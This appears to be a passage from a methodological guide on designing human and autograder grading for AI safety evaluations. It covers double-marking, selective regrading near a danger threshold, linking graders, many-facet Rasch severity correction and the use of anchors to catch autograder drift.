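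Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied a simpler case, in which an evaluator uses a limited number of unreliable labels to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. They proved that it is best to label more examples once each, rather than take a majority vote of several labels on fewer examples.

### When many raters per item work better

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a series of papers on tasks where people often disagree, such as rating the toxicity of social media comments. They simulate two models, one as good as possible and the other slightly worse, and compare them by how closely each model's ratings match people's ratings of the same items. They then estimate how many human ratings it takes to show the difference reliably.

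*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that the best split of a fixed budget between items and ratings per item depended on the measure of how well a model's ratings matched people's. With mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's rating of an item and the people's average rating, it could be worth collecting as many as 100 ratings per item, even though the same budget then covered far fewer items. More items with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was the number of items on which one model came closer than the other to the people's ratings.

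Homan and colleagues explain that a small change in an item's rating usually doesn't change which model is closer, so more precise ratings have little effect on the count. But every such change affects the mean absolute error.

Extra graders per answer help when autograders are compared by absolute error, as the running example shows. An organiser wants to compare two autograders, one that always gives the true score and one whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Measured against one human grader per answer, their mean absolute errors are 0.93 and 1.01, a gap of only 0.08, because the human's own errors hide most of the difference. Measured against the average of ten graders, they are 0.29 and 0.50, and the gap grows to 0.20. If the graders' errors are independent, using 1,000 grades to have ten graders score each of 100 answers detects the difference almost as well as having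 one grader score each of 1,000 answers. But ten grades per answer would be a very inefficient way to use 1,000 grades to estimate a model's average score.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of ratings that would suffice on several data sets. On every data set, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the best arrangement almost always had more than 10 ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) draws a rule of thumb from these findings, which is that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, and more raters are better for capturing the range of people's opinions.

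This rule depends on whether disagreement is noise or information. Two responses can both average 3 on a five-point harm scale even if every rater gives the first a 3, while half give the second a 1 and half give it a 5. An evaluator who wants to know how people react needs many ratings of each response to notice that the second one divides opinion. If raters split the same way on whether a laboratory plan would work, at least half of them must be badly wrong, and finding out who is right is more useful than knowing the exact split.

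These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the same person rating many items. One of its data sets, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. The table shows the number of ratings per item that worked best at the smallest sufficient budget, before and after the simulation tracked individual raters.

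| Data set and measure | Best ratings per item, raters not tracked | Best ratings per item, raters tracked | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 40 | 100 | 1,000 in both cases |
| DICES, match with majority | 40 | 40 | 5,000 in both cases |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 9 | 20 | Rose from 500 to 1,000 |
| Toxicity, match with majority | 1 | 1 | Rose from 500 to 2,500 |

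An evaluator shouldn't take the rise from 40 to 100 as a general recommendation. It applies to the mean absolute error and one similar measure, and 100 was the largest number the researchers tried. It also comes from simulations that scrambled 30% of the worse model's ratings. When only 20% were scrambled, the best number for the mean absolute error rose much less, from 80 to 100.

A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per item also covers only ten conversations. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of request, and ten conversations could easily miss the kind that matters. Ten may be enough in a simulation that spreads the worse model's mistakes randomly across all items.

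The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of more ratings per item from the effect of more raters. In the DICES simulation that tracked raters, the same people rated every item, so with one rating per item, a single person's severity would affect the entire result. In the running example, going from ten graders to 100 would reduce the effect of severity on a model's average from 0.19 marks to 0.06, even if each answer still received only one grade. Some of the benefit that Pandita and colleagues found may therefore come from having more raters overall rather than more ratings per item.

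The studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. If the goal is an average danger score from experts, the money is better spent on one grade per answer and a wide spread of graders. An evaluator who wants to know how the public would judge offensive content, or whether an autograder reproduces the range of people's views, may need dozens of ratings per item.

### Why England's exam boards said no

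England's exam boards decided against double-marking every script, even though individual scores matter a great deal to candidates. According to Ofqual's 2014 review, the boards processed around 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012, compared with about 2.5 million in the 1970s. Double-marking them all would have required twice as many examiners, when the boards already struggled to find enough to mark each script once. Because all the boards recruit from the same pool, they would have had to hire many inexperienced examiners at the same time, which could have made the marking worse.

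Double-marking would have roughly doubled the boards' spending on examiners' pay, which is one of their largest costs. The boards would also have needed new computer systems, and schools would have paid for both through higher entry fees. On-screen marking had made part of the process easier, since two examiners can mark the same script at once without posting it to each other, but about a third of scripts were still on paper. Fearnley had trouble recruiting enough examiners even for a trial, and lost one pair in business studies when an examiner dropped out late.

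Ofqual concluded that the small gain in reliability from double-marking might not justify the expense, and that better question papers and mark schemes would probably achieve more for a fraction of the cost. It noted that some other countries routinely double-mark, though their exam systems are generally much smaller.

A safety evaluation with 1,000 answers is smaller still, so the volume of work is no obstacle, but a shortage of qualified graders can be, as it can be for exams. If only a dozen available people can judge whether a laboratory plan would work, having two of them grade each plan halves the number of plans they can assess. Ofqual points out a similar difficulty with double-marking only the more subjective subjects, which would probably benefit most but are often the hardest to find examiners for.

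### Giving a second grade only where it matters

A compromise is to grade every answer once and give only selected answers a second grade. *Putting double marking to the test* (Cannings-John, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2005) presents a flowchart for deciding whether work needs double-marking, developed using case studies written by medical students in general practice. The two markers agreed reasonably well, but the reliability of a student's mark was only moderate, probably because of unexplained variation elsewhere in the process. If the same is true of a safety evaluation, for example because a model's results depend heavily on which questions it gets, double-marking won't fix the problem.

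Zahra and colleagues mention a version of double-marking in which only failing and excellent work gets a second mark, because those grades have the most serious consequences at a university. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent is a score close to the danger threshold, where a small error can change the verdict.

The next table shows a test of this on the 1,000 answers in the running example, assuming that true scores average 5 and that all distributions are bell-shaped. An answer counts as dangerous if its final score is 5 or more. If an answer has two scores, its final score is their average.

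| Answers that get a second grade | Second grades | Wrong verdicts | Dangerous answer (true score 5.5) missed | Harmless answer (true score 4.5) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 170 | 33% | 33% |
| First score from 4 to just under 5 | 167 | 150 | 21% | 40% |
| First score from 4 to 6 | 334 | 130 | 28% | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 27% | 27% |

Regrading only the answers within one mark of the threshold takes a third as many second grades as double-marking every answer, and achieves almost all of the improvement. It prevents one wrong verdict for every eight or nine extra grades. Double-marking the other 666 answers as well would take well over 100 grades for each further wrong verdict it prevents, which is worthwhile only if a single wrong verdict has very serious consequences.

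The second row of the table resembles an old practice of the exam boards. In the 1980s, nearly all A-level boards reviewed candidates who had just missed a grade, to make sure that marking errors hadn't denied them the grade they deserved. Cresswell (1986), in *A review of borderline reviewing*, argued that the usual procedures had considerable theoretical and practical defects. The table shows one problem with regrading only the answers just below the threshold, which is that it catches more of the dangerous ones but also increases false alarms, because nobody rechecks the answers just above it. An evaluator may accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous answers, but should make that choice deliberately.

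The opposite policy, rechecking only answers that scored 5 or more, is riskier in safety work because it misses answers wrongly scored below 5, as already noted for AISI's check of its laboratory plans.

Selective regrading also distorts a model's average if the organiser mixes the two kinds of final score. Answers that first scored between 4 and 5 will tend to score slightly higher the second time, because of the same selection effect as in trend scoring, so the second row of the table would raise the average. The organiser can avoid this by calculating the average from first scores alone.

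A second grade is most valuable when one answer can decide the verdict on a whole model. If a model's 1,000 answers all deserve a 2, ordinary grading errors will still give about five of them a 5 or more by chance. An evaluator who asks whether the model ever gave dangerous help would then wrongly conclude that it did. Blind second grades for those five answers would almost always expose the mistake, since an independent grader has only about a 1 in 200 chance of giving such an answer a 5 or more. Second grades wouldn't help if both graders misread the rubric in the same way.

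## Combining overlap, anchors and statistical correction

When two graders mark the same answer, their scores show how severe they are relative to each other. An organiser can use this to correct the scores they gave alone, so measuring severity doesn't require double-marking everything. But double-marking can't reveal leniency that the whole team shares. Anchors can, so using both methods lets the organiser compare graders with each other and with a fixed standard.

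### Linking the graders

A grading design is connected if a chain of shared outputs links every pair of graders. If graders A and B have both scored one output, and B and C have both scored another, the organiser can compare A with C through B.

Suppose instead that four graders work in two fixed pairs, one pair for an old model's answers and the other for a new model's:

| Grader | Answers scored | Average score |
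|---|---|---|
| A | 100 from the old model | 6.0 |
| B | The same 100 | 5.0 |
| C | 100 from the new model | 4.5 |
| D | The same 100 | 4.0 |

A is clearly 1 mark more lenient than B, and C is half a mark more lenient than D. But the old model's answers may be 1.25 marks more dangerous, or the two models may be equal and the first pair 1.25 marks more lenient. We can't tell from the scores which is true, and grading more answers in the same way wouldn't help, because in the measurement equation, adding 1 mark to the quality of every old answer and 1 mark to the severity of both A and B leaves every expected score unchanged.

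The remedy is for B to score 20 of the new answers as well. If B scores them 0.6 marks lower than C on average, then A, who is 1 mark more lenient than B, is 0.4 marks more lenient than C. By C's standard, the old model's answers average 5.6 (6.0 − 0.4 from A, or 5.0 + 0.6 from B) and the new model's average 4.5, so the real gap is about 1.1 marks. This estimate depends entirely on the 20 shared answers, which measure the difference between B and C with a standard error of about 0.3 marks. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) likewise notes that the accuracy of such links depends heavily on how many graders and tasks the groups share.

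Rotating the pairs avoids the problem if the graders follow the rotation plan. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that unsupervised graders may ignore the plan and never change partners. The ten graders in the running example would then form five separate groups. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for the Facets analysis software, recommends testing the design with made-up scores before grading starts, then analysing real scores as they arrive, while there is still time to repair the design with a few extra shared outputs.

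Once grading is over, the organiser can only add an assumption, for example that every group received equally good answers. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. If each of the ten graders scores 100 randomly chosen answers, a grader's average has a standard error of about 0.22 marks, so comparing averages measures the graders' severity about as well as 20 anchors would. But in the four-grader example, the assumption would remove the difference between the models, which is what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

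*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) describes a similar problem in a British exam for physicians. Candidates at overseas centres pass less often, and the most experienced UK examiners travel there, so comparing average marks would make those examiners look more severe than they are. McManus and colleagues could avoid this because two examiners watched and independently marked every encounter, and enough examiners worked at several centres to link the groups.

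### The many-facet Rasch model

Four graders are few enough to correct by hand. For larger teams with several criteria and irregular overlap, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates all the severities and qualities together. It describes the choice between two adjacent scores, k − 1 and k:

log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − step threshold

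The left side is the log-odds of the higher score, measured in logits. One extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is for any output to score well on that part of the rubric, and the step threshold is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k.

Suppose a criterion has three scores: 0 for no help, 1 for partial help and 2 for full help. Its difficulty is 0 and its two thresholds are −1 and +1. A grader with a severity of 1 logit gives an answer a 1. To find what a grader of average severity (0) would give it:

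1. With these thresholds, the expected score is exactly 1 when quality equals severity. The best estimate of the answer's quality from this one score is therefore 1 logit.
2. For the average grader, the log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2, so a 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, so those two scores are equally likely.
3. The chances of 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 : 7.4 : 7.4, or about 6%, 47% and 47%. The average is 1.4.

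The severe grader's 1 is therefore worth about 1.4. In practice the estimate would use several scores, since one is weak evidence. For an answer with a quality of 4 logits, the same severity lowers the expected score by less than 0.1, because almost any grader would give it a 2. Adding a fixed number of marks to all the severe grader's scores would not account for this difference.

The equation still needs a zero point. Analysts often set the graders' average severity to zero, but then any leniency the whole team shares raises the outputs' estimated quality. With anchors, the organiser can instead fix the anchors' quality and estimate the team's average severity from the scores.

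The overlap also has to include outputs that graders might score differently. A plain refusal that everyone scores 0 doesn't help measure graders' severity. It took Linacre ten years to notice a subtler gap in an often-analysed set of Olympic figure-skating scores. Every judge gave the top five performances 58 or 59 out of 60, and no other performance received more than 58 from anyone. Analysts could tell that the five were better, but not by how much. Safety answers that are either flat refusals or complete instructions could cause the same problem, so the shared set needs plenty of borderline cases.

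### How much correction changes the results

Correcting for severity would have changed few results in the physicians' exam. McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. Differences in severity accounted for about 12% of the variation due to candidates, stations and examiners. Adjusting for them would have changed the results of 4.1% of candidates, moving 2.6% from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. But each candidate had 14 marks from ten examiners, which had already averaged out much of the severity. When only one grader marks a model output, that grader's severity is not averaged out.

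The correction mattered more for the AI systems in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026), which reanalysed ratings OpenAI had collected of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For summaries with at least two raters, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently severe, and one kept unusually close to the middle of the scale.

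T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the Rasch correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and above the summaries written by people. The raters who scored the larger of these two models tended to be severe, including the one who favoured the middle of the scale.

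Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's conclusion that the raw rankings misrepresent the models seems too strong. A simpler Rasch model with no terms for raters had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third to second, so rater severity can't explain the whole change. They also fitted a separate statistical model for each source of summaries, because a combined version could not produce unique estimates. Separate analyses share a scale only if something links their zero points, such as common anchors, and they mention no such link. They also had no independent standard to show which ranking was right. They call the work a proof of concept, and it does show that the choice of correction can determine which model appears best.

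Fixing the scale first gives a clearer result, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found for hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They then had nine language models rate 70 of these comments, each of which already had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, so the 70 comments served as anchors.

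All nine language models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they judged comments hateful more readily. An analysis of the models alone could not have shown this, because a shift shared by all nine would have raised the comments' scores instead. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, using a larger set of comments. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.92), so an evaluator who looked only at the ranking would have missed the shift.

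A single severity figure for each language model also hid differences between questions and the effect of their order. The models were more likely than expected to apply the overall label "hate speech" but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. The models agreed well with each other about violence (alpha was 0.76), but the thresholds between the five answers to that question were out of order, so the answers didn't work as a scale. These findings concern mostly English comments, with one rating per comment, and a model that is more likely than the median person to call a comment hateful isn't necessarily wrong.

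### What the Rasch model takes for granted

The standard model gives each grader one severity estimate for the whole project. If a grader starts 0.5 marks too severe and ends 0.5 marks too lenient, the estimate is about zero and the correction does nothing. The gap between the two reviewers of the interviewing agent changed from batch to batch and differed between parts of the rubric, so a single estimate for each reviewer would have been a poor fit. An organiser can estimate severity separately for each week or criterion, but each estimate then uses fewer scores and needs its own overlap.

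The standard model also treats all graders as equally consistent and ignores the order in which they score. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. The model lets a grader's severity on one output depend on the quality of the one before. For example, if this effect is 0.2, a grader who has just read an output 2 logits above average will on average be 0.4 logits more severe on the next. The model also lets graders get better or worse at telling good outputs from bad ones over time, as they might when they warm up or tire.

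Mignemi and colleagues' model doesn't correct every kind of drift. They distinguish it from models in which severity itself changes over time, and its curve for warming up and tiring is an average over all graders. They applied it to ratings of smells and of health professionals, so its performance on AI outputs is unknown. It also requires a record of the order in which each grader worked. Organisers should keep one anyway, though giving each grader the outputs in a different random order is a simpler protection.

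No version of the model can find an error that every grader and every anchor shares.

### Autograders as second markers and as screens

An autograder can supply second scores for every answer at very little cost. In the statistical model, it is another grader with its own severity. Dubois and colleagues show how to estimate this severity while comparing AI models, treating people and autograders as two groups of graders. Their framework adds a separate term for each combination of grader and AI model, which can reveal an autograder that favours answers from its own model family. Subtracting one severity figure from all its scores wouldn't correct this bias.

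Their method also pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores towards the group's average. In the running example, a grader who looks 0.9 marks too severe on only 5 seeds is probably about 0.58 marks too severe, because part of the 0.9 is likely to be chance. Dubois and colleagues used simulated data throughout, so their examples show what the framework can detect but can't establish how common these faults are.

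Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, compared autograders with people. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that an autograder scored laboratory protocols about as well as human experts in preliminary tests, but they said firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of instructing an autograder against expert scores. The simplest, which puts the whole rubric in one prompt, generally worked best. On 48 biology answers, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with 19% for three research assistants with little training in biology. After allowing for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not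 statistically significant. On school essays, the autograder's scores were 3 points closer to the experts' than those of three administrative assistants, a significant difference. The autograder also cost less than a thousandth as much.

These results support using an autograder in place of a non-expert second marker, but not in place of an expert. They also show that an autograder's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and responses, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the original rubric and 44% with one rewritten by a language model. An organiser should therefore test the exact prompt on the anchors, even if the same autograder has done well before.

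Confident prose may inflate both an autograder's score and a human's, so averaging the two may work less well than double-marking by graders whose errors are independent. A more cautious approach is to have people regrade the answers on which the two scores differ widely. The organiser should add a random sample of the remaining answers, because comparing scores can't find mistakes that both made.

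Screening is riskier if people never see the answers that the autograder scores low. Suppose people grade only the answers it scores 3 or higher, and its random error has a standard deviation of 1.0. If it is neither severe nor lenient, it will screen out an answer worth 5 about 2% of the time. If an update makes it 1.33 marks more severe, that rises to about 25%.

Shifts of that size do happen. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Severity changed significantly in all five comparisons of an older version with a newer one. In the largest change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, equivalent to the 1.33 marks above. Sunkavalli reached all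 the models through one commercial platform, so changes in how the platform ran them may have contributed to the shifts.

A small set of anchors is often enough to detect this. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest, of 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Anchors also remove much of the severity. Adjusting each autograder's average with 10 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and 100 essays reduced it only to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreement about particular essays, which no single adjustment can remove.

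### When the human anchors are unreliable

All of this assumes that the human scores on the anchors are sound. If they contain a lot of random error, a good autograder looks worse than it is. In the running example, a perfect autograder would correlate at only 0.86 with a single human grader. Dev and colleagues suspect that wrong reference scores and ambiguous questions already limit how much improvement their tests could detect.

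Inconsistent anchors can also make an accurate autograder look faulty. Because of the selection effect seen in trend scoring, a perfect autograder will seem about a mark too severe on answers that one ordinary grader scored 9, and too lenient on those with the lowest scores. An organiser who stretches the autograder's scores to match the grader's will make them less accurate.

Sunkavalli's autograders showed this pattern strongly. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. A second human score is needed to tell how much of this pattern is real. Sunkavalli then checked four sets of English essays that had two independent human scores, using one score to sort the essays and the other to judge the autograders. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

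Differences in severity between the people who mark the anchors do more damage, because marking more anchors doesn't average them out. Suppose one expert marks all the anchors for model A and another marks all those for B, and the organiser adjusts the autograder separately for each model. With the expert severity assumed earlier (typically 0.38 marks), the two experts' standards would typically differ by about 0.54 marks, and this would appear in the results as a difference between the models. Having the same experts mark every anchor blind prevents this, though the standard they share may still be wrong.

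### A combined plan for the running example

The following plan for the ten graders and 1,000 answers needs 1,550 grades, 150 more than using anchors alone and 450 fewer than double-marking everything.

| Task | Grades |
|---|---|
| Three experts each mark 50 anchors | 150 |
| Ten graders each mark 10 anchors in a qualifying test | 100 |
| Ten graders each mark 10 hidden seeds | 100 |
| One grader marks each of the 1,000 answers | 1,000 |
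| Another grader marks 200 of those answers | 200 |
| Total | 1,550 |

Once the experts have agreed the marks, the organiser might use 15 anchors for teaching, 10 for the qualifying test and 15 as seeds, and keep 10 in reserve to check for drift in later years.

The organiser then assigns the answers at random, giving every grader the same share of each model's answers, and picks 200 of them at random for a second blind score. Spreading these over all 45 pairs of graders gives each pair four or five shared answers and each grader 40, so every grader is linked directly to every other. The organiser should mix seeds and second scores into ordinary work throughout the project.

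Twenty anchors measure a grader's severity with a standard error of 0.22 marks. The double-marked answers give separate evidence of how the graders compare with each other, and combining the two reduces the standard error to about 0.16. The next table shows the effect, using the same rule as before for flagging graders and ignoring the small errors in the definitive marks.

| Fault | Where it shows | Chance of noticing it |
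|---|---|---|
| One grader is 0.6 marks too severe | Anchors and double-marked answers | 96% (77% with the anchors alone) |
| One grader has twice the usual random error | Scatter of that grader's 20 anchor scores | 98% |
| The whole team is 0.5 marks too lenient | Average of all 200 anchor scores | Nearly 100% |
| The team becomes 0.5 marks more lenient halfway through | First 50 seed scores against the last 50 | About 70% |
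| Graders read the rubric in two ways on 40 answers | At least one 4-mark gap between second and first scores | 99% |
| The same, but on only 5 answers | At least one 4-mark gap | 45% |

The last two rows depend on somebody investigating the gaps. About 14 of the 200 double-marked answers will differ by more than 3 marks through ordinary error, so the organiser has to read the graders' reasons to find the few gaps that come from the rubric. If the rubric's wording is at fault, correcting the scores for severity won't help.

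The plan does much less for individual answers. Correcting for severity lowers the error variance of a single score from 1.36 to about 1.03, but the dangerous answer whose true score is 5.5 still has a 31% chance of scoring below 5, down from 33%. If it is one of the 200 double-marked answers, the chance is 24%. An evaluator who needs reliable verdicts on single answers should also regrade every answer within one mark of the threshold, which would take about 270 more grades. An autograder could screen the other answers for large mistakes.

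The plan will also miss a grader who is severe only on a rare topic that no anchor covers, and any mistake that the three experts share. An outside expert who scores some of the anchors blind might reveal a shared mistake.
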